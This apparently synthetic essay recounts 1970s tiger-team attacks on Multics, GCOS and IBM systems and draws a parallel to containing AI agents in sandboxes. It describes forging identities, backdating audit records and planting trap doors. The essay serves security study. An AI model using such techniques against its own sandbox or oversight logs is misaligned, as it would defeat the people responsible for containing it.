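# Tiger-team penetration tests of secure operating systems and their lessons for AI containment

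## Why the military attacked its own computers

A tiger team is an authorised group that attacks a computer system to test its protection. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, such teams attacked time-sharing operating systems, which let many people use one computer at once. These penetration exercises were planned attacks on running systems, with agreed goals and limits. The makers said these systems kept each user out of everyone else's data. The US military needed to know whether that was true, because it hoped to keep secrets on machines that people without full clearance would also use. The teams got into every commercial system they attempted, according to Walker's 1980 survey from inside the Department of Defense, *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*.

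### Many users on one machine

When a computer served one user at a time, secrecy depended mostly on physical security. Lipner recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that defence and intelligence agencies ran their computers in locked vaults. An operator could run a secret job, remove the tapes and erase the memory before starting the next person's work.

Time-sharing ended that by letting several people use one computer at once. Users sat at terminals, often far from the machine, and the processor worked on each program for a short interval before moving to the next, picking up each one where it had left off. It was fast enough that users rarely noticed one another. An expensive processor no longer stood idle while one job waited for its tape, but several people's programs and data now sat in the same memory at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger,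 1997) dates the US military's distinctive concern with computer security from this change.

The core of the operating system, which engineers of the period called the supervisor, keeps users apart with some help from the hardware. The processor has two states. In user state, a program cannot start input or output or touch memory outside its own region. On many machines, a "bounds register" holds the limits of that region, and the hardware blocks any reference beyond them. In supervisor state, or privileged mode, these restrictions don't apply, because the supervisor has to manage memory and move data for all users. A user's program that needs a file therefore sends a request to the supervisor, which does the work in privileged mode and returns the result.

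The supervisor is the weak point because it has unlimited access even when it acts for a user who should have very little. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an Air Force panel, explained that on most systems a supervisor routine could not identify its caller, so it could not judge whether a request was proper for that caller. And because any part of the supervisor could access any part of memory, every part had to be correct. By then, operating systems had passed 100,000 instructions. A single flaw, meaning a mistake in design, code, hardware, configuration or operation that lets someone break the security rules, could expose the whole machine.

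A time-sharing system has to protect its users from one another's buggy programs to work at all, but Anderson did not think this made it secure against deliberate attack. A buggy program rarely hits a gap in the protection, and does not set out to exploit it. An attacker looks for the gap and, as Walker pointed out, can then use it quickly and repeatedly with little risk of detection. The designers had meant their controls to contain errors, and had assumed a benign environment, in which every user is already trusted to some degree and deliberate attack seems unlikely.

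### The cost of keeping secrets apart

The US government classifies defence information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and gives people clearances to match. To see a document, a person needs both the right clearance and a "need-to-know", an official decision that their job requires access to it. A computer with multilevel security holds information at several of these levels, serves people with different clearances at the same time, and shows each person only what they are allowed to see.

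The Air Force's Military Airlift Command shows why the military wanted cleared and uncleared people to be able to share a computer. Its cargo and passenger service was nearly all unclassified, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970, Lipner writes, it had asked for mainframes that could process the classified missions while people with no clearance used the same machines. The command told Anderson's panel that less than one percent of the data in its planned system was classified, but even that small amount was enough to bring the rest under the same rules.

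Since no available computer could be trusted to keep classification levels separate, the Air Force had to separate them in other ways. Some sites bought a computer for each level. Others ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, wiped the machine between sessions, or put encryption equipment on terminals that never handled classified information. Many cleared every user for the most highly classified information on the system. Anderson estimated the extra cost at about $100 million a year.

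That figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on one percentage, chosen by a panel that was recommending a research programme. The panel began with $342 million a year for data-processing staff and equipment, added $5 million for guarded premises, and judged that the workarounds raised the cost of an average system by about 40%, with individual systems ranging from 10% to over 100%. A footnote describes the 40% as a share of the $347 million total, which would be $139 million. The published number is right only if the 40% is a mark-up on what the same work would have cost on shared machines, which gives 347 − 347/1.4, or about $99 million. Even if the estimate were far too high, tens of millions of dollars a year would still have depended on whether an operating system could keep two users apart.

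### What the two panels concluded

The Department of Defense set up a task force on the problem in October 1967, under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), first circulated as a Confidential document, and Ware's open edition appeared in 1979. The task force concluded that existing technology could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where cleared users work at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not in an open environment, where some users have no clearance and work at unguarded terminals.

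Nobody could test a large operating system for every set of conditions that might arise. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that the designers had not foreseen and so had never checked for. Before a system handled classified data, it needed certification, a formal statement by a responsible body that it was secure enough for a stated use. The task force therefore wanted certification to include attempts to penetrate the system, some of them unannounced, by competent people who had not designed it and did not run it.

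The report amounted to a refusal of Military Airlift Command's request, but the command did not withdraw it. The problem passed to the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, where Major Roger Schell was sponsoring work on secure systems. Schell's commanding officer pressed for expert opinion to support that work, which, according to Lipner, led to the panel whose report Anderson wrote. Lipner and two members from the National Security Agency sat on the panel, which met six times in 1972.

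The panel focused on what it called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at everything else on the system. Guards, vaults and encrypted lines protect against outsiders and do nothing to stop such a person. Clearing every user to the top level removes the threat only by definition, because everyone is then cleared for everything on the machine, and it was one of the practices that cost so much. Anderson concluded that commercial systems had no adequate defence against a malicious user, and that adding security to a finished system would not provide one.

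The panel also estimated the work factor, which is the time, skill and money an attacker needs to break a system. It calculated that someone who knew a commercial system could break it as delivered with a month's work or less, at a total cost under $3,000. Repairing every known flaw would raise the cost only to about $8,000. Rewriting selected parts might raise it to between $100,000 and $250,000. Only a complete redesign, at more than $10 million for each type of system, would block the attack.

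These estimates are not equally reliable. The figure for unrepaired systems came from experience with penetration exercises. For repaired systems, the panel had evidence from at least one case. After a successful exercise against a large system, its user and its manufacturer spent 10 to 15 man-years on more than 250 changes, and a second exercise then succeeded in less than one man-week. The figure for partial rewriting was a projection, and the entry "blocked" for the full redesign was a hope, since nobody had yet built such a system.

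### The reference monitor

Repairs failed for a deeper reason, too: nobody could say what a fully repaired system would look like. Anderson complained that the earlier task force's criteria were necessary but not sufficient, and suspected that listing them had done some harm. The panel instead proposed the reference monitor, an idea it took from recent academic work on protection.

A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every access to data. It compares each attempt by a "subject" (a user, or a program running for that user) to reach an "object" (a file, a program, a device) with a list of what that subject may do. To count as one, a mechanism must meet three conditions:

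- It is tamper-proof.
- It is always invoked, so that no access goes around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which Anderson's second volume equates with being able to prove it correct.

Suppose a programmer with a Secret clearance wants to read a Top Secret file of flight plans. If the monitor is not tamper-proof, her program can add a line to the list of permissions giving her the right to read the file. The monitor, working as intended, then approves her next request.

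Now suppose the list is safe, but the monitor checks only requests to open a file. The printing service reads the disk directly, so she can print the flight plans without the monitor checking her request.

A failure of the size condition is harder to notice. Suppose the list is safe and every request goes through the monitor, but the monitor has 200,000 instructions and compares the wrong two entries in one rarely used branch. No one can examine all of that code, so the mistake stays there until someone finds it, either by accident or by looking for it.

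Anderson applied the conditions to the GCOS III operating system on Honeywell's HIS 635 computer. The machine's bounds register does part of a monitor's work by confining user programs to their own memory. But most of GCOS III runs in supervisor state with that check off, so the check is not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is considered the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. Anderson noted only one thing about tamper-proofing, that several penetration exercises against the system had succeeded. The panel thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

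The panel acknowledged that the idea assumes the system has identified each user correctly, the premises and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. The hardware and software that implement the idea are called a security kernel.

### Four ways of gaining confidence

Whoever has to decide whether to trust a system can draw on four kinds of evidence.

Design review means judging a system's security from its architecture and documents, without reading all its code or attacking a running copy. It can happen early, before anyone has spent money on the wrong design, and it can expose a structural fault such as the suspended checks in GCOS III. It cannot reveal that a programmer failed to implement the design correctly. MITRE, a research corporation that advised the Air Force, recorded a judgement of roughly this kind on Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a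 basic goal. A joint "Security Design Analysis" team that included Honeywell, the seller, concluded that Multics with additional software controls gave "a reasonable assurance" against leaks of Top Secret data to people cleared only for Secret. The team accepted it only for a machine on which everyone held at least a Secret clearance. An Air Force assessment did find significant vulnerabilities in Multics, though Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, rated it more secure than its contemporaries.

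A code audit examines the program itself, line by line or with tools that search for suspicious patterns. Walker reports that by the early 1970s researchers had automated part of the search, sparing them much tedious reading. An audit catches mistakes that design documents don't show. But large programs are hard to audit, and a search for known kinds of mistake cannot rule out an unknown kind. Walker wrote that "there will always be that one remaining flaw" that nobody has yet discovered.

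A penetration exercise tests the running system, including how its owners have installed, configured and operated it. A successful attack shows that the system is insecure, and Anderson noted that certification attempts based on penetration had generally ended in refusal. An unsuccessful attack could not have justified approval, because the result depends heavily on who is on the team and another route may always exist. Anderson therefore called the teams' value as a test questionable, even though he reported that no known tiger team had ever failed.

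A mathematical proof can show that a program obeys a security rule on every possible run, which no amount of attacking can do. Someone writes the rule in formal logic, translates the program into the same logic, and derives that the program always follows the rule. But the proof holds only under its assumptions about the machine and the programming language, and it is only as useful as the rule, which may be hard to state precisely. According to Anderson, the longest programs with proofs in 1972 had a few hundred lines, and even a minimal security system would have been ten to a hundred times longer.

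In a survey, Walker divides a system into layers and asks how to check each one. From top to bottom, the layers are the security policy, the detailed specification, the program as people write it, the machine code that a compiler translates it into, and the hardware. A mistake in any layer can undo the rest. Walker rated the risk highest in the specification and the written program. A design review can examine the specification but not the written program.

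People who run AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running programs and commands, now face the same choice of evidence. They usually put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Like the malicious user, the agent already has legitimate use of the machine, so the sandbox has to provide what Anderson wanted from the reference monitor, "containment of programs in execution". The operator has to decide what evidence is enough to justify relying on the sandbox.

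## The Air Force evaluation of Multics, 1972 to 1974

The Air Force Data Services Center supplied computing to the Pentagon, where some people worked with Top Secret data and others with nothing classified. It wanted one time-sharing system for all of them. In February 1972 the Electronic Systems Division, where Schell worked, identified Multics as a candidate. The Air Force offered Honeywell a research project to strengthen the system's security, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Karger and Schell recalled in 2002 that the Air Force attacked Multics to get evidence that the system needed this work.

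Honeywell had some reason for its confidence, since even the people who broke into Multics rated it above its competitors. Multics is therefore a good test of how much security a sound design guarantees.

### Segments, rings and two machines

MIT's engineers conceived Multics in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine shared by many customers whose interests might conflict.

Multics stores everything in segments, which are named blocks of memory that each hold one thing, such as a program, a document or one of the supervisor's tables. Each segment has an access control list of the people who may read, write or run it. When a program requests a segment, the supervisor looks up the user on that list and fills in a descriptor, which records where the segment is in memory and what this user may do with it. The processor then checks the descriptor every time the program accesses the segment.

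Suppose Jones may read a file of flight plans but not change it. The supervisor gives his program a descriptor that permits reading but not writing. If the program tries to write to the file, the processor blocks the attempt, and no programmer had to foresee it. On most other systems, programmers had to anticipate each kind of access and write a check for it. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, called that approach "a battle of wits" and considered the uniform treatment of segments the most outstanding feature of the Multics controls.

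Multics used protection rings to separate the supervisor from users' programs. Most machines had two levels of privilege, but Multics had eight, numbered 0 to 7. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0, the most privileged, and ordinary programs usually ran in ring 4. A program could enter a more privileged ring only through a gate, an entry point that the ring's programmers had provided for outside callers.

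Gates can let a caller misuse ring 0's privileges. When Jones's program calls ring 0 to get the length of a file, it supplies an address where ring 0 should write the answer. Ring 0 can write almost anywhere, so if Jones supplies the address of a supervisor table and the system doesn't check whether Jones himself could write there, ring 0 will overwrite the table for him. Multics therefore required the system to validate every argument (each value or address that a caller passes in) before a more privileged ring used it.

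The Air Force team attacked Multics on the Honeywell 645. The machine's hardware supported segments but not rings, so Multics simulated rings in software. It kept eight descriptor tables for each user, one per ring, and switched tables whenever a program crossed between rings. Software also had to validate the arguments passed between rings. The 645 also had a "master mode" in which the processor skipped all permission checks.

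The Honeywell 6180, which replaced the 645, came too late for the main exercise. It implemented protection rings in hardware. Each address carried the number of the ring it came from, and the processor applied that ring's permissions even when the supervisor used the address. These checks stayed on in privileged mode.

### The plan

Schell ran the exercise with Paul Karger, a second lieutenant in the same office, and support from MITRE. It was part of a wider evaluation of Multics that lasted from March 1972 to June 1973 and produced a four-volume report. Karger and Schell hypothesized that the basic design of Multics was sound but that its builders had implemented it ad hoc, leaving weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They had less than half of one person's time for the work, so they set out to find just one flaw in each area.

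Because of this modest goal, the team stopped looking in an area once it had what it needed, and never examined some large parts of the system, such as input and output. The number of flaws it found therefore can't be used to estimate how many there were.

The team developed each attack on the 645 at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, before using it against the 645 at MIT. At Rome they guessed at a weakness, confirmed that it existed, and worked out how to exploit it. A half-finished attack can crash a system, and a crash at MIT might have given them away. Karger and Schell later pointed out that when an attack has been rehearsed elsewhere, a detection system at the target would see only one anomaly and would have to respond before the attacker erased the evidence.

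The team tried to read or change sensitive data without the staff noticing, as a foreign agent would, but had to avoid doing real harm. It bought computer time under contracts that allowed security testing, kept its attack programs encrypted when not in use, and stored its notes in a safe approved for Top Secret documents. The Air Force published the report only after the flaws it described had been repaired.

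### A check that the hardware had lost

Everything in Multics depended on the processor reading descriptors correctly, so Karger and Schell first wanted to know how often that hardware failed. They wrote a program called the Subverter that attempted, once a minute, something the hardware should forbid. It ran for 1,100 hours on the MIT machine over about a year and detected no component failure that affected security.

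Karger and Schell took this as a sign of good reliability, but the test was fairly weak. If failures happen at random, a machine that averages one every 15 days of running still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,100 hours without any. So the result rules out frequent failures but not one every few months, which would still matter for a computer holding Top Secret files around the clock.

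The Subverter work did lead the evaluators to a design error in how the 645 handled its "execute" instruction, which made the processor carry out another instruction stored elsewhere. When the instructions and data were arranged in one particular way, the processor skipped its permission check, and a program could access a segment without permission. This broke the most basic rule in the Multics design, that the hardware checks every reference to a segment.

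Honeywell told the team informally that engineers had introduced the error in a field modification to the 645 at MIT, a machine already in service, and had then made the same change to the processors at every other site.

MIT's engineers reached a similar explanation. *Ancillary Reports* (Clark, 1977) contains a set of memos in which they analysed how each repaired flaw had got in. According to one memo, the processor handled permission checks for the execute instruction as a special case, and the field change had apparently disabled one of those checks by accident. Special cases tend to cover rare events, so ordinary use of the machine would not have revealed the loss. The memo concluded that even a sound design should be recertified after every modification.

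A reviewer of the 645's original design would have found the check and correctly approved it. That approval would have stopped being valid once the field modification was made, but nothing in the design documents would have shown this. The number of similar errors in the 645 is unknown because the team lacked a full set of circuit diagrams and made no systematic search.

### Three flaws in the supervisor

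The team had planned to find one software flaw and found three.

The first was in the argument validator, the software that imitated what the 6180 would later do in hardware. The validator followed the address supplied by the caller to a segment and checked that the caller had permission to use that segment. A ring 0 routine then followed the same address and did its work. But the 645 also let programmers build addresses that advanced by one step each time the processor used them. With such an address, the validator could reach data that the caller was allowed to change, and the ring 0 routine could then reach data that the caller was not allowed to change.

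Karger and Schell thought validating arguments in software was a sound idea on a machine without ring hardware, but the implementers had overlooked a class of addresses. By early 1973, MIT had independently changed its validator to reject these addresses, but the Rome machine was still running an older version, and the team confirmed the flaw there. According to memos that Clark published, MIT's engineers found about 30 other problems with how arguments were validated when they systematically reviewed the supervisor's entry points. In many cases, a programmer had declared an argument read-only although the routine also wrote to it. Some gates had no validation at all, apparently because only trusted staff could call them.

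The second flaw came from an attempt to make Multics faster. When a program did something the processor could not complete, such as dividing by zero, a module called the signaller reported the fault to the program. The signaller needed master mode, which skipped permission checks, so the design initially confined master-mode code to ring 0. Every fault then required crossing into ring 0 and back, which was slow on the 645. To avoid these crossings, the designers moved the signaller into the user's ring, where any user's program could call it.

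They thought this was safe because the hardware let outsiders enter a master-mode module only at its first word, where code could examine each caller. But that code was meant to catch mistaken calls from other parts of ring 0, and it could not stop a hostile user. If a caller supplied an impossible value, the code used a pointer it had not yet checked to find and call a routine that would crash the system. By altering the pointer, a user could make the processor jump, still in master mode, to almost any instruction. Clark's memos trace these mistakes back to at least 1967. Someone had proposed a special audit of master-mode code in the user's ring, but nobody carried it out.

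Karger and Schell traced the problem to the decision to move the module out of ring 0. The ring mechanism protected master-mode code only while it stayed in that ring. Once the code was outside, its safety depended on a programmer having anticipated every possible attack, and Multics was meant to avoid such a battle of wits.

The third flaw began with a reasonable change to a register on the 645. The register held the location of the stack, the area where programs keep their temporary data. In the early design, only master-mode code could change this register, and ring 0's fault handlers relied on that restriction. When a fault occurred, they used the register, without first checking its value, to find a safe place to save the processor's state.

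The lock got in the way of programming language designers, who wanted to switch between stacks quickly, so MIT removed it in 1971. The engineers knew that some ring 0 code depended on the lock and began an audit to find it all, but they never finished. Karger and Schell add that most of the few dependencies the audit found went unrepaired until much later.

The pair guessed that the audit had missed something, and found that it had. A user could put a chosen value in the register, cause a fault, and make the supervisor overwrite its own protected data with the processor's saved state. Privileged code must not trust a value that an unprivileged program can change. MIT fixed the flaw with three one-line checks.

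The size of ring 0 helps explain why the audit stalled. In September 1973, Victor Voydock of MIT took a census of ring 0, which Clark also published. By then the supervisor was running on the 6180. It had about 157,000 words of code and fixed data and 1,201 entry points, and Voydock estimated that it came from some 44,000 lines of source code. MIT's group had considered reading all of it to see whether each program did what it should, but gave up the idea because ring 0 was too large and complex and nobody had a precise specification of what it was supposed to do. So Multics came close to meeting the first two conditions for a reference monitor but was much too large to meet the third.

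### Forged names and forged dates

Multics had procedural controls as well as hardware and software ones. It recorded logins, encrypted passwords, and limited dangerous maintenance tools to named staff. The team used the software flaws to test how well these controls worked against an attacker who could read and change the supervisor's memory.

Maintenance staff had one command to display any word in memory and another to alter it. Multics let only certain people use them and printed every alteration on the operator's console, so that an operator who saw something suspicious could shut the system down. Karger and Schell wrote their own versions, which exploited the flaws and so needed no permission and printed nothing.

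The team then changed its user identity. When someone logged in, Multics stored that person's name in a ring 0 segment and checked it against the access control list of every segment the person requested. The designers considered the stored name impossible to forge because ordinary programs could not reach it. The team could now replace it with any other user's name, including the system administrator's, without a password. The login records showed nothing unusual, and the impersonated user could keep working normally.

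They had worried that the forged name would expose them, because Ring 0 sometimes printed disk error messages on the operator's console with the user's name in front. But the supervisor kept two copies of the name, one for printing and one for checking access, and they changed only the second.

Multics also recorded when each segment was last used and last modified, at such a low level that bypassing the recording was nearly impossible, and the team did not try. They let the system record their visit, then set the dates back with a routine that staff used when restoring files from backup tapes. Only maintenance staff should have been able to call this routine. A forged identity would have got round that restriction, but another mistake let any user call the routine anyway. Multics did not write the dates of the visit at once, so the team had to wait a few minutes before replacing them.

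The team also copied the password file and recovered its passwords, although these were of little use because the team could already act as any user. They used the same access to plant trap doors in the system's software.

Karger and Schell concluded that such procedural controls were only security blankets unless the underlying hardware and software worked. The evidence supports this conclusion for records kept on the machine under attack. A log on paper or on a separate computer would have been harder to alter, but it would still have contained only what the compromised supervisor sent it.

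### What the attacks cost

The team divided each attack into three stages and estimated the cost of each stage. Identification meant finding the flaw, usually by reading the system's program listings. Confirmation meant using the flaw, however crudely, to gain unauthorized access. Exploitation meant building tools that made the attack convenient to repeat.

The evaluation took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Identifying the flaws took 73 of those hours, including 60 for the hardware flaw. Each of the three software flaws took an hour or less to identify, which leaves about ten hours for the rest of the identification work. The remaining 184 hours, more than two-thirds of the total, went to confirming the flaws and building the tools.

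Karger and Schell had not recorded their costs as they worked. They called the figures conservative and thought the true costs were probably somewhat lower. The table leaves out the time they spent writing the Subverter and breaking the password encryption, because neither was directly part of penetrating the system.

It also leaves out what the attackers already knew. The report describes the necessary skill as that of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming on Multics. Nine months of full-time work is about 1,500 hours, nearly six times the total in the table. The attackers also had the program listings and a second Multics machine to practise on. A well-prepared person therefore took an hour to find a flaw, and someone starting from nothing would have taken far longer. But a government that wanted Pentagon secrets could have afforded to train someone,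 who could then have used the same knowledge to find further flaws.

The Multics total is about six and a half working weeks, which makes it look somewhat harder to break into than a commercial system, for which Anderson's panel had allowed a month and $3,000. But those weeks covered several separate attacks and the tools for them, and a real intruder would have needed only one of the software flaws to reach everything on the machine. The figures are no evidence that the better design had made Multics much more expensive to break into. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the panel's estimate includes labour and the $1,560 does not, and nobody had the same team attack both kinds of system.

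### The 6180

The new machine, the 6180, removed the flaws that the team had used. Its processor validated arguments itself each time the supervisor used one, so attackers had no separate validator to mislead. It also had no master mode, which eliminated the master-mode signaller that an attacker could capture. The MIT engineers whose memos Clark published were impressed by how many problems disappeared when fairly simple hardware replaced complicated software.

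The 6180 had flaws of its own. The first time someone from the Air Force office logged in and ran the Subverter, one of its tests crashed the system. The hardware was still very new, and Honeywell expected to find faults in it. Even a brief examination of the software turned up several flaws, any one of which could expose all the information on the machine. The team exploited one in under five hours.

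One flaw resembled the problem with the signaller. The 6180's hardware could restrict outside callers to the proper entry points at the start of a gate, but only if the supervisor set a limit on each gate. The supervisor did not set these limits, so a caller could jump into the middle of privileged code.

MIT kept a confidential list of such problems. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) described about twenty that remained wholly or partly open in February 1974. By then the supervisor was setting limits on its own gates by a makeshift method, but users who wrote gates still had no way to set them. Another entry concerned the ring hardware. More than 20% of the procedures in ring 0 had been compiled with an old version of the compiler, whose code could copy an address without its ring number. The processor might then apply the supervisor's permissions to a user-supplied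 address. Saltzer and Hunt recommended recompiling the old code, which they thought acceptable only if an audit confirmed that it never handled such addresses.

Some of the entries describe partial repairs. In one case, users could crash the system by overflowing a table. The engineers had added checks for the most common accidents, but Saltzer and Hunt noted that a determined attacker could still exploit the underlying weakness. Several other problems could only deny people service, but many could expose or alter their data.

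The basic mistake behind the validator flaw also survived the change of machine. In November 1974, Harry Forsdick and David Reed of MIT examined about 170 entry points to ring 0 on the 6180, looking for routines that read the same argument more than once. If a caller changed the argument's value between readings, such a routine could check one value and act on another. The new hardware checked that the caller had permission to use each address, but not that the value stayed the same. According to Clark's collection, about 50 of the entry points read an argument more than once, and nine of those could have led to serious breaches. Richard Bisbey, an outside researcher, later pointed out another case that Forsdick and Reed's two search methods had both missed.

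### The verdict, and the arguments over it

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not certifiably secure and that the Air Force could not use it in an open environment. They considered it acceptable in a benign environment, where Secret and Top Secret work ran on the same machine and every user had at least a Secret clearance. They also thought it was a suitable base for a secure system if the Air Force rebuilt the supervisor around a security kernel.

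The joint design team had set the same limit on who should be allowed to use the machine, but for a different reason. The team had expected the software to prevent leaks. The exercise showed that any competent user who wanted Top Secret files could have taken them, and that the safety of the arrangement came from the clearances, because people with a Secret clearance were unlikely to try. This was a strong reason not to admit even a few users without clearances, which an official who had read only the design analysis might have thought safe.

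MIT's engineers drew a more optimistic lesson from the same flaws. In the letter accompanying the February 1974 list, Saltzer wrote that none of the problems found so far was a fundamental design error, and that MIT could correct them all "without revision of any basic assumptions". This agrees with Karger and Schell's starting hypothesis. Each flaw, taken by itself, supports that hypothesis, and the repairs were often a few lines long.

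If a supervisor is too large to read and has no precise specification, its engineers can fix every known flaw and still have no idea how many remain. Whether that is a design error depends on whether size is part of the design. Anderson's panel had made size a design requirement, and Karger and Schell followed the panel. MIT's group seems to have accepted the point in practice, since it spent the next three years studying how to make the supervisor simple enough to audit.

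Honeywell's public account was more favourable than either. According to Karger and Schell, Honeywell claimed in a press release that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them had been fixed, and that the Air Force had now "certified" the system. The text appeared in an internal newsletter and in a newspaper in Phoenix, where Honeywell had a Multics machine. The Air Force had certified nothing, and Honeywell had not cleared the release as its contract required. The team responded by making an operator's console print an unauthorised message that quoted the release. By 2002 Karger and Schell could no longer find a copy of either publication, so these details rest on their account. But MIT's list does show that many problems were still open in February 1974.

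As the Air Force had wanted, the exercise led Honeywell to take on the security work it had first declined and to put the resulting improvements into the standard product for all its customers.

A rumor also spread that the attacks had succeeded only because the attackers had special access. It had some basis, since Karger and Schell had both worked on the Multics development team at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. They replied that they had left the team months before anyone thought of the exercise, and that they used no privileged accounts on the MIT machine or on Honeywell's in Phoenix. Both sites routinely sold computer time, and any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. They did have privileged accounts on the Rome machine and at the Pentagon, which they used to show that an attacker could rehearse on a duplicate system and to confirm that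 a trap door had reached the Pentagon's copy of Multics.

This answers the charge about accounts, though the two men were not ordinary users. They knew the system from the inside and had a good idea of where its builders had cut corners. They could test their suspicion about the unfinished audit in an hour, but an outsider might have needed months to form it. However, a former developer working for a hostile government would have had the same advantage, as would anyone who patiently read the source code that MIT left open to its users.

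## Other penetration exercises and how often they succeeded

Karger and Schell found flaws in Multics quickly because they had helped to build it. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California company that tested its clients' computers, devised the flaw hypothesis method, which a team could apply to a system it had not built. Weissman first described it in 1973, and Richard Linde, also of SDC, wrote about it in *Operating System Penetration* (1975).

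### The flaw hypothesis method

Attackers of the period had few tools. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the existing techniques "quite primitive" because they consisted mainly of people searching source code for weaknesses by hand.

The testers also had nothing to test against. A tester normally compares a program with its specification, but a security flaw is something the system can do that no specification mentions. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, explained how SDC dealt with this problem. The team writes its own list of possible flaws, one to a page, and treats each as a hypothesis to confirm or reject.

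Before writing the list, the team studies the system's control structure, meaning which protections depend on which others. Suppose a file is safe only if the password check works, the check works only if nobody can alter the stored passwords, and those passwords are safe only if the memory protection holds. The team maps these dependencies and considers whether a user could bypass, disable, alter or deceive each protection. A user who breaks the memory protection can get around everything that depends on it.

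Then the team meets to suggest possible flaws. Weissman ranked ten sources of ideas by how productive they had been. Flaws that earlier teams found in similar systems rank highest. Unclear parts of the design are also promising, and so are interfaces between components, because often nobody is responsible for designing the interface. Plain coding errors come last because they follow no logic, so a team can't find them by reasoning. For each suspected flaw, the team estimates how likely it is, how much damage it could do and how much work it would take to confirm.

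Team members next try to confirm the suspected flaws, starting with the most likely and most damaging. They check most of them by reading the code and working out what would happen. They run a live test when that is quicker, often for flaws that depend on timing. Preferably, they do this on a separate copy of the system, because a successful test can crash the machine or destroy files.

When the team confirms a flaw, it generalises by asking what caused the flaw and where else the same cause might have produced others. In one IBM system, SDC traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of standard code that programmers insert into their own, and the same error turned up in other places that used the macro. The team also looks for minor flaws that together do serious damage, a technique Weissman calls "beading". It then recommends repairs, or precautions outside the computer where a repair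 is impractical.

Weissman estimates that four people who spend six months on a weakly protected system will write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess the 400 most important, and confirm 50 to 100, or one flaw for every one or two person-weeks. About 600 less promising hypotheses remain unchecked. If only one in fifty of those were correct, the system would still contain a dozen flaws that the team had already thought of. Exercises usually end because the money has run out, but Weissman also found that people became less productive after about six months because the work wore them out.

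Weissman wanted teams to look for flaws rather than pursue a prize, such as a dummy secret file, because preparing a complete break-in uses up time. In the early 1980s, a "highly sensitive agency" gave one team a week to reach a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. The team took control of the operating system within an hour. An error in the team's code then made a terminal print endlessly, which revealed the break-in to the agency's observer. The agency stopped the exercise at once, convinced that it needed a serious search for flaws.

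### GCOS and the failure of repairs

Anderson's panel had used GCOS as its example of a system without a proper reference monitor. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described how tiger teams he belonged to attacked three GCOS installations. The teams acted as Anderson's malicious user, who has legitimate access to a small part of the information on the machine.

The first installation was in the Pentagon, where GCOS handled Secret work for the Air Staff through guarded terminals. Some officials wanted to add unguarded terminals for unclassified work and rely on passwords to keep the Secret and unclassified work separate. But when GCOS checked a password, it left a copy of part of the password list in memory. The team found that a user could print this copy without leaving a trace.

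Some supporters of the plan replied that government designers would have avoided such mistakes because they were more aware of security. An organisation that processed intelligence data had worked hard to repair basically the same system and was confident in the result. The team easily bypassed the repairs. Any user could access everything on the machine, as well as classified information on other computers in its network.

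The third installation belonged to a major command and control system. Schell doesn't name it, but it was probably the World-Wide Military Command and Control System, which SDC was also studying, according to Saltzer's *Ongoing Research and Development on Information Protection*. The system's advocates assured users that it would be secure because the contract required it to be. After an extensive evaluation, the team found many deep flaws that nobody could practically repair, and Schell reports that the final verdict was "insecurable".

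One GCOS flaw that Weissman describes suggests why repair was so difficult. GCOS let users suspend a session and resume it later. It saved the suspended program in the user's own file space, along with control information that the supervisor would rely on when the program restarted. A user could edit that information and resume with full privileges. A programmer could correct this one feature, but wherever the supervisor and a user's program exchange data, a designer can again make the mistake of keeping the supervisor's data where users can change it.

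Schell gives another example of security added afterwards, on a computer he does not identify. Officials were recommending a set of programs to keep classified and unclassified jobs apart. The machine had no remote terminals, but users could submit unclassified jobs without a security check. The team used such a job to break into the underlying operating system. It then altered the separation programs to save hidden copies of classified jobs, which a later unclassified job collected. Schell concluded that the added programs had made the problem worse.

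Schell had a stake in these accounts. The Air Force had just cancelled the security kernel programme he had led, with about $8 million of work done and $10 million to go, and he was arguing that only a security kernel would work. He described only exercises he had taken part in and warned readers against drawing conclusions about which flaws or manufacturers were worst. The GCOS cases are still useful because the same system failed three times, twice after people had promised that effort or contract terms would make it safe.

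### IBM's systems

One of Schell's exercises involved an IBM 370 that held Air Force information about competing bids for contracts. It offered time-sharing through terminals in uncontrolled areas. The team discovered that any user could print the file containing everyone's passwords by asking for it by name. The designers had built a password system but overlooked that users could print the password file like any other.

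The main operating systems for the IBM 370 came from OS/360. Saltzer reports that IBM produced a special version of OS/360, the Resource Security System, in which it fixed all known ways of crashing the system and added controls modelled on military classification. IBM tried it at four sites, including MIT, to learn how much the controls slowed the machine and whether users found them convenient, so the trial provided little evidence of how well the system would resist attack.

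SDC attacked a successor, OS/VS2 Release 3. Weissman says people had expected its flaws to be hard to find, citing a 1974 article in IBM's technical journal. In January 1976, L. M. Galie and Linde reported that they had found more than twenty flaws in under ten hours. They were still confirming about one per person per hour, and said that only lack of time had limited the total.

That is at least forty times the rate Weissman gives as typical. Experience may partly explain the difference, because SDC had been attacking IBM systems since at least 1973 and past flaws are the best source of new hypotheses. The team may also have accepted weaker proof, because ten hours leaves little time for live tests. Even if half of the twenty were mistaken, two people would still have found ten real flaws in a working day.

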